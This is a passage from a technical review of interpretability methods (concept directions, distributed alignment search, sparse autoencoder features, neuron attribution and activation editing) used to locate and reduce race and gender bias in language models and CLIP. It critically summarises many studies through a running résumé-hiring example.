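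They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 work-related questions from 20 professions. They added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman" after each question, sometimes followed by the user's profession. The scores passed basic checks. Users whose profession matched the question scored higher in nearly all professions, and adults scored higher than children.

The differences by race and gender did not follow a single familiar stereotype. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, Black women and Hispanic women scored higher than other groups, and White men scored considerably lower. It is unclear how reliable these gaps are. Fuentes and Mueller interpret them as latent biases, but the caption of their main chart, which shows race and gender separately, reports no significant differences for either. The evidence for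 an effect of income is stronger, because the reading level of the replies also varied with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

To test whether the direction affects behavior, they added or subtracted a multiple of it at a middle layer. Adding it made the replies more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. They then asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that signaled race and gender. The table shows how often each model output Yes.

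| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Moving along the expertise direction changes hiring decisions, but the direction may not represent expertise in particular. It overlaps heavily with directions for other good qualities, such as adaptability and collaboration. In Llama-3-8B, adding the collaboration direction raised the hiring rate to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 85.4%. Both directions may partly reflect general approval of the candidate.

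Results from Llama-3-8B also show that a direction can control a decision without explaining how the model normally makes it. Subtracting the expertise direction more than halved the hiring rate, but the candidates the model rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16).

Hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In Gemma-2-9B, they ranged from 76.6% for White women to 80.2% for White men. The average internal expertise scores in that model ranged only from 67.01 for Black men to 67.28 for White men, and the paper's appendix reports no significant differences in any model. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal scores differed, which would mean that the outputs hid a bias, but these detailed results don't support that conclusion.

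A small effect is still possible. The gap of 0.27 is not much smaller than the 0.37 gap between accepted and rejected candidates in the same model. Every résumé appeared with all four kinds of name, so comparing scores within each résumé would be more sensitive than comparing group averages.

### A gender direction without labels

Handwritten sentences build the researcher's idea of a concept into the direction. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own answers to sort the examples instead. They gave eight chat models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence described. For each sentence $x$, they computed

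$$s_x = P(\text{female}) - P(\text{male})$$

where each probability is a total over words such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". Sentences with a score above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 the male set, and the rest the neutral set. The vector for the female set is a weighted average:

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_x s_x (h_x - \bar{h}_0)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

Here $h_x$ is the activation at the last token and $\bar{h}_0$ is the average activation for neutral sentences. Sentences that the model associates more strongly with women therefore get more weight. Cyberey and colleagues computed $v_M$ for the male set in the same way, scaled both vectors to length 1, and subtracted one from the other.

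On new sentences, the projection's correlation with $s_x$ ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across models, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for an ordinary difference of means. The improvement was largest in Qwen-7B, from 0.69 to 0.88.

Some of this correlation comes from the design. The prompt asks for a gender, $s_x$ is the model's answer, and the activation comes from the position just before that answer. The selected layers were also late in the network. A direction that represented only "the next word is female" would produce just as strong a correlation.

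A test with names is better evidence that the direction represents gender more broadly. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what job a person with a given first name has in a given industry. The name was the only clue to gender. Feminine names had positive projections, masculine names had negative ones, and gender-neutral names were generally closest to zero. Removing the projection from the activations also narrowed the gaps in predicted job titles, such as "nurse" and "software engineer".

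They removed the projection in all eight models and measured the typical size of $s_x$ (its root mean square) before and after. These are four of the results:

| Model | Correlation of projection with $s_x$ | Size of $s_x$ before | Size of $s_x$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

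Cyberey and colleagues consider the correlation a good guide to how well the removal works. But the first two models had the same correlation and starting score, and the removal eliminated nearly all of the effect in one and only half in the other. A smaller $s_x$ is also not always an improvement. The researchers neutralized the gendered words in only half of the dataset, so in the other half the model may have become worse at reporting a gender that the sentence states.

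They also built a direction for race by comparing text in African American Language with text in mainstream White English. This direction may represent dialect as much as race. Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the dialect unchanged, so it might barely move the activations along this direction.

### Projecting single attention heads

Projection can also help narrow a search to individual components. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applied it to CLIP, which represents images and text in the same vector space, so the researchers could build directions for images from words alone. Their female direction, for example, is the average vector of five phrases such as "Woman" and "Female person".

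They used 25,416 photos of people in 42 professions. For each profession, they averaged the output of each of the image model's 384 attention heads and compared it with the directions for gender, age and occupation. A head became a candidate if it aligned clearly more with one demographic direction than with the others and also aligned somewhat with the occupation direction.

CLIP labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. To summarize such gaps, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted profession is unrelated to the person's group and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. They then replaced the output of the candidate heads with its average over all photos:

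| Heads replaced | V before | V after | V after replacing random heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gender heads | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 | 64.30% → 64.72% |
| Three age heads | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 | 64.30% → 64.50% |

The reduction for gender was small overall but much larger for doctors. Replacing one head in the last layer lowered their V from 0.399 to 0.237, and replacing all four lowered it to 0.212. CLIP then recognized 29.6% of female doctors correctly, up from 13.4%, but its accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. Another of the four heads had passed the same projection test, but replacing it alone slightly increased the gap for doctors.

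Replacing the age heads had little effect overall. For security guards, who had the largest age gap, it raised V from 0.238 to 0.247. This may be because age is spread over more heads than gender, or because the directions built from phrases are worse at finding it, but Yasser and colleagues do not determine which.

The evidence for the gender heads is weaker than the comparison with random heads suggests. The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of cutoffs for choosing candidates and kept the one that gave the lowest V on these same photos without reducing accuracy. They did not run a similar search for the random heads. The photos are also not paired, so the male and female doctors may differ in clothing or surroundings as well as gender.

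### Why a projection doesn't establish a cause

In two invented models, the name swap changes the activation by the same vector, (3, 1, 0), so the projection of that change onto any given direction is the same in both. The models differ only in the weights that later layers apply to the activation when they compute the logit difference.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
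| Effect of the name swap | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effect after removing the group direction from the difference | 0 | 0.60 |
| Effect of adding the competence direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Effect of adding its part outside the group direction, scaled to (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 |

In model 1, the name affects the answer only through the group direction, and the projection of 2.6 on competence is misleading. In model 2, the group direction has no effect, although the swap moves the activation furthest along it. Only an intervention can distinguish the two models.

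The intervention must also account for the overlap between the competence and group directions. Adding the competence direction raises the score even in model 1, because doing so also adds some of the group direction. That increase alone would wrongly suggest that model 1 uses competence. The last row therefore adds only the part of the competence direction that is perpendicular to the group direction.

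With fixed weights $w$, the effect that passes along a direction $c$ of length 1 is the product of two numbers:

$$(\Delta x \cdot c)(w \cdot c)$$

A direction's contribution to the effect is the projection onto that direction multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it. These contributions add up to the whole effect when the directions are perpendicular, but not when they overlap. In model 2, the original competence direction contributes 2.6 × 0.48 = 1.25, about twice the effect it is meant to explain.

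Interventions need a random baseline too. *CogBias* (2026) built directions for cognitive biases and used them to steer two models. The results did not differ significantly from those of random directions in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found the same for a direction built to capture religious bias, although its direction for age outperformed random ones. As with scaled patches, an effect that appears only far above the swap's natural size is weak evidence about the swap.

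### When there is no clean direction

Subtracting two averages always produces a direction, even if the concept doesn't have one. The individual pairs can reveal this. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes collecting the differences from many minimal pairs and calculating how much of their variation a few directions can explain:

$$R_k^2 = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

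The $\lambda$ values are ordered from largest to smallest, and each is the average squared length of the differences along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. If $R_1^2$ is close to 1, nearly all the differences lie along a single line.

Suppose half the résumés are for engineering jobs and half are for nursing jobs. If the name swap changes the activation by (2, 0) for engineering and (0, 2) for nursing, the average change is (1, 1), but no individual activation moves in that direction, and $R_1^2$ is only 50%. If the changes are instead (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is zero, so a difference of means misses the effect. $R_1^2$ is 100% in this case because the swap moves every activation along the same line, in opposite directions for the two jobs. The average and $R_1^2$ together distinguish these cases.

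Sood adds three checks. Directions estimated from two random halves of the pairs should agree. Movement along the direction should match independent ratings of the concept, and it should not mainly follow changes in something else, such as text length. If the differences don't concentrate in a few directions, the halves disagree, or the match with the ratings is very poor, the investigator should report that the data don't support a clean direction for this concept in this model.

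Agreement between pairs also helps predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviors and found that steering was more reliable where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Different wordings of the training prompts produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, so a direction that passes the steering test may not be the only one that can.

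A model may use a concept even if a search for a single direction representing it fails. The information may be spread across several directions, a possibility that *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) raises for the choice between "a" and "an". If the name swap shifts the model's activations in different directions for engineering and nursing résumés, the investigator has to find those directions together and test their joint effect on the answer.

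## Narrowing a layer down to a subspace, features or neurons

A concept direction depends on the researcher's guess about which concept matters. The researcher can instead search for the smallest part of an activation that, when copied from one run into another, changes the answer the same way swapping the name would. That part may be a subspace, a set of learned features or a few neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

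If the résumés differ, patching a whole activation also copies information about the donor candidate's qualifications. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions to copy and leaves the rest unchanged.

Let $H(s)$ be the donor's activation and $H(t)$ the recipient's, at the same layer and position. The matrix $P_R$ keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps everything else. The patched activation is

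$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

Suppose name B gives the activation (1, 4, 2), name A gives (4, 5, 2), and later layers compute the score using the weights (0, 0.6, 0). If $R$ is the second coordinate, the patched activation is (1, 5, 2) and the score rises by 0.60. If $R$ is the first coordinate, the patched activation is (4, 4, 2) and the score stays the same, even though the two activations differ most in that coordinate.

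In a real model, the useful directions rarely line up with single coordinates, so DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and uses some of the rotated coordinates as $R$. The model's weights stay fixed. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to include.

Each training example for a name subspace pairs two candidates, a donor and a recipient, who differ in both name and qualifications. The target is the answer the model gives when the donor's name replaces the recipient's in the recipient's prompt and nothing else changes. A subspace that also copied the donor's grades would often produce a different answer, so training pushes the subspace towards what the name contributes.

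The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where swapping the subspace gives the same answer as swapping the name}}{\text{all test pairs}}$$

The test pairs need to be balanced so that changing the name flips the answer in half of them. If it flips only 12% of answers, a subspace that does nothing scores 88%, compared with 50% on a balanced set.

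A high score still doesn't show that the subspace represents the group. In a task about whether one word's meaning implies another's, the original DAS paper found a subspace that matched the intended relation perfectly but could be split into parts that represented the individual words. A subspace trained on names may likewise represent individual names. Swapping its contents between two names from the same group can test for this. If the subspace represents only the group, its contents should barely change.

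### A race subspace in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied DAS to a problem very similar to the hiring example. In their ADMISSIONS task, a model reads an applicant's name, grades, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and decides whether one of 20 universities should admit them. Their HIRING task covers 40 jobs and gives the model the applicant's experience, degree and referrals. They drew the names from lists of 100 for each of four groups: Asian, Black, Latino and White.

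They tested Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. Their BiasScore compares the four decisions that each set of qualifications receives, one for each race:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions for profile $i$, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. A profile contributes 0 if all four agree, 43.3 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.54 in ADMISSIONS means the decision varied with the name for 27% to 31% of profiles. Like a flip rate, the score doesn't indicate which group the changes favor, and it includes changes that another name from the same group might have caused.

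Telling the models to be fair did not help. When Nguyen and Tan added a sentence asking Gemma not to discriminate, its ADMISSIONS score rose to 19.60 and its acceptance rate fell by 25 points. Some other wordings made Gemma reject everyone.

They then trained subspaces on the residual stream at several positions and every layer. For Gemma, IIA at the final token reached 85% in layer 10 for ADMISSIONS and 84% in layer 12 for HIRING. At the last token of the name, it reached only 66%, perhaps because names and universities of different lengths misaligned the tokens. LLaMA's best result was just over 70%, also at the final token. High scores from patching the final token don't show where the racial difference arises, which is true of any patch at that position.

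The subspaces were also large, with 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA. They could therefore contain a lot of information unrelated to race.

Nguyen and Tan tried two edits to the subspace to reduce the bias. The first, averaging, replaces the subspace's contents with their average over applicants of all races. The second, projecting out, sets the contents to zero.

| Model and task | Edit | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
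|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ADMISSIONS | None | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| | Averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| | Projecting out | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Gemma, HIRING | None | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| | Averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
| | Projecting out | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
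| LLaMA, ADMISSIONS | None | 14.20 | 56.00% | 51.25% | 51.50% | 50.50% |
| | Averaging | 9.58 | 50.00% | 52.75% | 54.75% | 56.00% |
| LLaMA, HIRING | None | 26.79 | 83.00% | 65.75% | 78.75% | 50.00% |
| | Averaging | 37.84 | 19.75% | 68.75% | 54.50% | 84.50% |

The four columns on the right give acceptance rates. In Gemma, averaging cut the ADMISSIONS score by more than half and reduced the largest gap between groups from 12.25 points to 5.25. It also reversed the order of the groups, leaving White applicants with the lowest rate. The order also reversed in LLaMA's HIRING task, where the acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to under 20% and the bias grew.

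Projecting out the subspace in Gemma's HIRING task gave a perfect BiasScore because the model rejected every applicant. Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace had the same result in both tasks, so the collapse provides little evidence about race. Setting hundreds of coordinates to zero can give later layers values far from any they normally receive. Averaging the coordinates instead keeps them near typical values. Affine editing uses the same idea when it shifts activations towards a chosen average.

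Nguyen and Tan next tested whether a subspace that Gemma learned from ADMISSIONS would work elsewhere. At layer 11, they compared averaging the race subspace with two edits that did not use it: removing a random subspace and averaging the whole activation.

| New setting | BiasScore before | After averaging (change in acceptance) | Comparison edit (change in acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRING | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4 points) | Random subspace removed: 3.95 (+6) |
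| ADMISSIONS as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37 points) | Random subspace removed: 6.52 (+23) |
| ADMISSIONS with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21 points) | Whole activation averaged: 5.05 (+16) |

The race subspace transferred to the new task, although removing a random subspace worked almost as well there. The race subspace failed when only the layout changed. The bulleted list had a lower score because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as using the race subspace, so the subspace added little.

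For the prompt format, transfer worked better in the opposite direction. A subspace learned from bulleted lists lowered the score for ordinary text from 10.94 to 6.44 and changed acceptance by only 2 points. None of LLaMA's subspaces usefully reduced bias in a new setting. A subspace found with one résumé template therefore may not work with another.

### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

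A learned subspace can control the answer even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

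If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that mixes the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer. The patch activates the second unit because the two inputs give the first unit different values, although no real input activates the second unit.

The same could happen in a hiring model. One direction might encode the name without affecting anything later, while another might push the answer towards Yes but be the same for both names. A search optimized only for the right final answer could combine the two directions and appear to have found how the name affects hiring.

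Makelov and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to find single directions that encode the order of the two names, which the model uses to choose the correct one. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the other name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
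|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the three attention heads that earlier work identified as using this signal. The direction learned in the residual stream passes both comparisons. The direction learned in the MLP loses most of its effect when the patch leaves out the part that the output weights map to zero, and patching the whole MLP doesn't help at all.

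Such directions are easy to find in an MLP. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also found misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which may explain why editing a fact can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate it.

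### The reply and what to check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network. Patching this unit gives an output of 5, but patching only the part of its direction that affects the output through the output weights gives 1.8. The test therefore classifies the unit's direction as an illusion, even though both sides agree that the unit carries the signal.

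The figure is 1.8 only if the remaining part of the direction is left shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has only one output and the readable parts of both directions lie along the same line. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test works, so the GPT-2 results matter more.

Wu and colleagues also question those results because the direction in the MLP changed the model's choice in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. By comparison, IIA was around 85% in one of their own studies. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component with nearly half the required effect is still important, since three such components together would change the choice.

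Part of the dispute is whether "illusion" is the right word. The MLP might contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, in which case patching one of them reveals something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. For tracing bias, the pathway is relevant only if an ordinary name swap uses it. Otherwise it can't explain the 0.60, although it might still be useful for editing the model.

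*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) connects the problem to the more general one of interventions producing activations that the model would not normally have. Moving along a dormant direction always does this, because real inputs don't vary along it. The paper also recounts an argument that a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping could match a network to any causal explanation, which is a reason to keep the search linear.

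Nguyen and Tan searched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such errors less likely, and their IIA was high for Gemma. But a subspace of 500 dimensions offers many ways to influence the answer, so it needs further tests. For a subspace in the hiring example, an investigator can make these checks:

1. Search the residual stream before searching inside an MLP.
2. If the subspace is inside an MLP, patch only the part that the output weights can read, and separately patch the whole MLP. Be suspicious if the effect disappears both times.
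3. Compare the patched activations with ordinary ones, and check that the two names already differ along the part that affects the answer.
4. Test on names, jobs and templates that were not part of the training. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when it learned from only a few names.
5. Repeat the search with random weights in the same component, and compare the result with a random subspace of the same size.
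6. Find out which components write to the subspace. If the three attention heads from the earlier search carry the name's effect, their outputs should differ along it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

DAS can show that 500 directions together change the answer, but it doesn't label them. A sparse autoencoder offers smaller pieces that don't depend on the hiring question. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

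$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Each feature has a direction $d_k$ and a strength $f_k$, and $b$ is a constant. On any given input, $f_k$ is zero for most features. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They remove a feature by setting its $f_k$ to zero.

Near the output, where the answer depends on the activation through fixed weights $w$, the effect of a name swap is approximately

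$$w \cdot \Delta x \approx \sum_k \Delta f_k \, (w \cdot d_k)$$

As with concept directions, both factors matter. Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Strength with name A | Strength with name B | Effect on the score per unit | Contribution to the swap's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

A search by correlation selects features 1 and 3 because their strength varies with the group. A search by attribution selects features whose removal would change the answer. For name A, it ranks feature 2 first, at 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, and feature 3 second, at 0.60. Only the product of a feature's change in strength and its effect on the answer identifies feature 3 as the whole cause.

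### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared the two kinds of search in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each one. Race and gender are relevant to labeling names, but not to labeling professions such as "nurse" or "engineer". Education is sometimes relevant to a profession, since some jobs require a degree.

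Before any edit, when the model wrote a label after a name, it gave the expected race for 94.9% of names and the expected gender for 87.3%. For professions, Shan and Mueller measured bias as the KL divergence from a reference distribution, which was uniform for race and gender and came from US labor statistics for education.

Their attribution score for a feature $f$ is the change in the log-probability of the model's answer $y$ when the feature is removed:

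$$\text{IE} = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f = 0)$$

Integrated gradients estimated each feature's effect on the output by averaging the slope of the output as the feature goes from zero to its actual strength. The correlation search measured how closely each feature's strength followed the group label. For each method, the top 100 features per layer were removed at the last token of the listed item.

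| Task used to find the features | Method | Change in bias about professions | Change in accuracy for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | Attribution | −6.1% (gender) | +0.8% |
| Race of names | Attribution | −34.2% (race) | −2.1% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | Minimal reduction (race) | −14.5% |

Removing the features selected by attribution reduced race and gender bias by 6% to 34%, with little harm to the model's ability to recognize names. Removing only the features that both methods selected wasn't safer, because it could increase race bias by more than 95%.

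For education, the ranking of the methods reversed. Removing attribution-selected features increased the bias by 75.5%, while removing correlation-selected ones reduced it by 30.7%. After the attribution edit, the model gave "Bachelor's degree" for most professions, including for every teacher, regardless of what the job requires. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse. The correlation edit spread teachers across several levels and moved lawyers further towards doctoral degrees, closer to the statistics.

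Results for individual jobs also differed from the average. Removing the race features lowered the divergence by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. For gender, the divergence stayed the same for nearly every job, and the small average improvement came from a few jobs such as cook and CEO.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic recognition use separate mechanisms, but their evidence supports only a partial separation. The separation is clearer for gender than for race, where some edits seriously damaged name recognition. The features that attribution selected mostly responded to formal or technical language that didn't explicitly mention a group, and they may have influenced how the model chose labels in general.

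The test also differs from a demographic swap, because the model had to assign a race or gender to each profession and scored best when it used all labels equally often. A model could score well and still change its hiring decision when the name changes. To use these features in the hiring example, an investigator would need to remove them while running the model on paired résumés and measure the 0.60 again.

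### Neurons that respond to race cues

Neurons are already part of the model, so defining them takes no extra training. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched for race-related neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes to recognize race from the final layer's activations, then looked in the last four MLP layers for neurons that write in directions similar to the probes'. They kept the neurons whose output vectors matched words related to the racial group.

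The neurons matched more than group labels. In Llama, one matched Chinese surnames, and others matched countries or regions. Hu and colleagues therefore separated "direct" neurons, which they found using clinical notes that state a patient's race, from "indirect" neurons, which they found using notes that mention only a language or country.

To test the neurons' effect, the researchers gave the models sentences with only indirect cues and asked for the patient's race. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Most of Qwen's errors were also White patients labeled as Asian, while Mistral's most common error was labeling White patients as Black. For the patients each model had misclassified, the researchers then altered the neurons associated with the wrong label. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that every neuron strongly suppressed the words it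 normally promotes.

Reversing the direct neurons eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. Accuracy rose to 100% in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Reversing the indirect neurons left some of the errors. In Llama, the indirect neurons for Asian patients were more active than the direct ones but had less effect on the answer. With a factor of 20, Qwen gave an unusable answer in 63% of cases.

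Hu and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control the bias. Reversing the direct neurons worked because they are close to the output and promote words such as "Asian". Reversing them therefore makes that answer less likely for any patient, including patients for whom it is correct. A hiring model answers Yes or No, so suppressing the word "Asian" might not affect its decision.

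### Scores with and without a sign

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) searched with paired prompts, such as "A man approached the officer" and the same sentence with "woman". For each neuron $i$, they averaged the activation $a$ over all tokens in each prompt and took the absolute difference:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \bar{a}_{i,p}^{(1)} - \bar{a}_{i,p}^{(2)} \right|$$

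Here $P$ is the set of pairs. Martra and colleagues call this a BiasScore, but it is unrelated to Nguyen and Tan's measure. Because the score uses an absolute value, it can't distinguish a neuron that amplifies a bias from one that restrains it.

Suppose one neuron adds 0.50 to the effect of the name swap, a second reduces it by 0.30, and the rest of the model adds 0.40, for a total of 0.60. Both neurons respond strongly to the name, so both get high scores. Removing the first cuts the effect to 0.10, removing the second raises it to 0.90, and removing both leaves 0.40.

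The results look like such a mixture. Martra and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured religious bias with BBQ, which has questions both with and without the information needed to answer them. Positive scores mean the model's answers lean towards the stereotype.

| Model | Neurons removed | Bias without the needed information | Bias with the needed information |
|---|---|---|---|
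| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced one kind of bias and increased the other, and removing 40 increased both. In the larger model, removing 20 reversed the sign of one score. The effect on the smaller model's writing was also unpredictable. Removing the same five neurons for race made a police officer's imagined reply to a Black man less violent but made neighbors more hostile to a Latino family.

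Four versions of the smaller model, each with 5 or 20 neurons removed, kept an average of 99.49% of the original's performance on tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, so the edit did little general damage. However, many of the changes in bias were also small. Comparing them with the effects of removing random sets of neurons would help show which changes are specific to the chosen neurons.

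Martra and colleagues propose a signed score based on prompt pairs where one prompt is known to produce the more biased answer. The sign of a neuron's change still doesn't show which way the neuron pushes the answer, so the investigator would also need an attribution score.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, also use a score with a sign. One version looks for neurons that make the model more certain of a person's group after a stereotyped cue. The other is closer to a demographic swap: it gives the model sentences that differ only in the group and compares the adjectives or nouns it predicts. The score for neuron $j$ is

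$$\text{score}_j = \bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \text{JSD}(\alpha \bar{h}_j)}{\partial h_j} \, d\alpha$$

where $\bar{h}_j$ is the neuron's normal activation and JSD measures how much the predictions differ between groups. This is again an integrated gradient. A positive score means that the neuron increases the difference, and a negative score means that it reduces it. Lin and colleagues select the neurons with the highest scores and fix them at a constant value.

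The second version gave these results:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias: stereotyped minus opposite answers, in points | 25.26 → 1.02 | 91.42 → 3.04 |
| StereoSet, gender: stereotyped choices (ideal: 50%) | 77.34% → 69.84% | 82.40% → 67.46% |
| BBQ: correct when the information is missing | 54.50% → 74.46% | 58.95% → 68.08% |
| BBQ: correct when the information is present | 91.18% → 88.95% | 84.61% → 79.95% |

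The bias fell on every test, but accuracy dropped somewhat when the question contained the answer. An older attribution method reduced the WinoBias gap in Llama-3.2-3B even further, to 0.25 points, but in 13% of cases the model chose neither of the two valid answers. Lin and colleagues also used StereoSet to compare the first version of their method with 50 random selections of neurons. Their selection brought the stereotype scores closer to 50% in all four categories, and the model's language quality was slightly worse only for professions.

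These "neurons" are the numbers in the vector that the model converts directly into scores for words. The earlier layers have already run by that point, so the method can find where to block a difference but not where it began. The method also changes every answer the model gives, including those where group information is relevant.

In the hiring example, an investigator could apply a signed score to the neurons or features that receive the output of the three attention heads. Before editing the model, the investigator could patch the selected set on new name pairs to measure how much of the 0.60 it accounts for.

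## Choosing and applying an intervention

With a direction that carries some of the name's effect, an investigator can edit activations while the model runs. Let $h$ be an activation and $u$ a direction of length 1, so that $h \cdot u$ is the activation's projection onto the direction. The three common edits are:

$$\text{steering:} \quad h' = h + \alpha u$$

$$\text{ablation:} \quad h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

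$$\text{affine editing:} \quad h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ to the projection. Ablation sets the projection to zero. Affine editing sets it to a neutral value $b$, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Suppose the average projection is 3.0 for names from A's group and 1.0 for names from B's group, so $b$ is 2.0. If the current activation projects to 2.4, affine editing moves it to 2.0, between the two averages, while ablation moves it to 0, below both.

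Suppose name A projects to 3.0 on the direction, name B projects to 1.0, and each unit adds 0.30 to the hiring decision's logit difference. The direction then accounts for the entire 0.60 gap between the two names.

| Edit | Projection, A and B | Logit difference, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 and 1.0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Steering, $\alpha = -1$ | 2.0 and 0 | 0.50 and −0.10 | 0.60 |
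| Ablation | 0 and 0 | −0.10 and −0.10 | 0 |
| Affine editing | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

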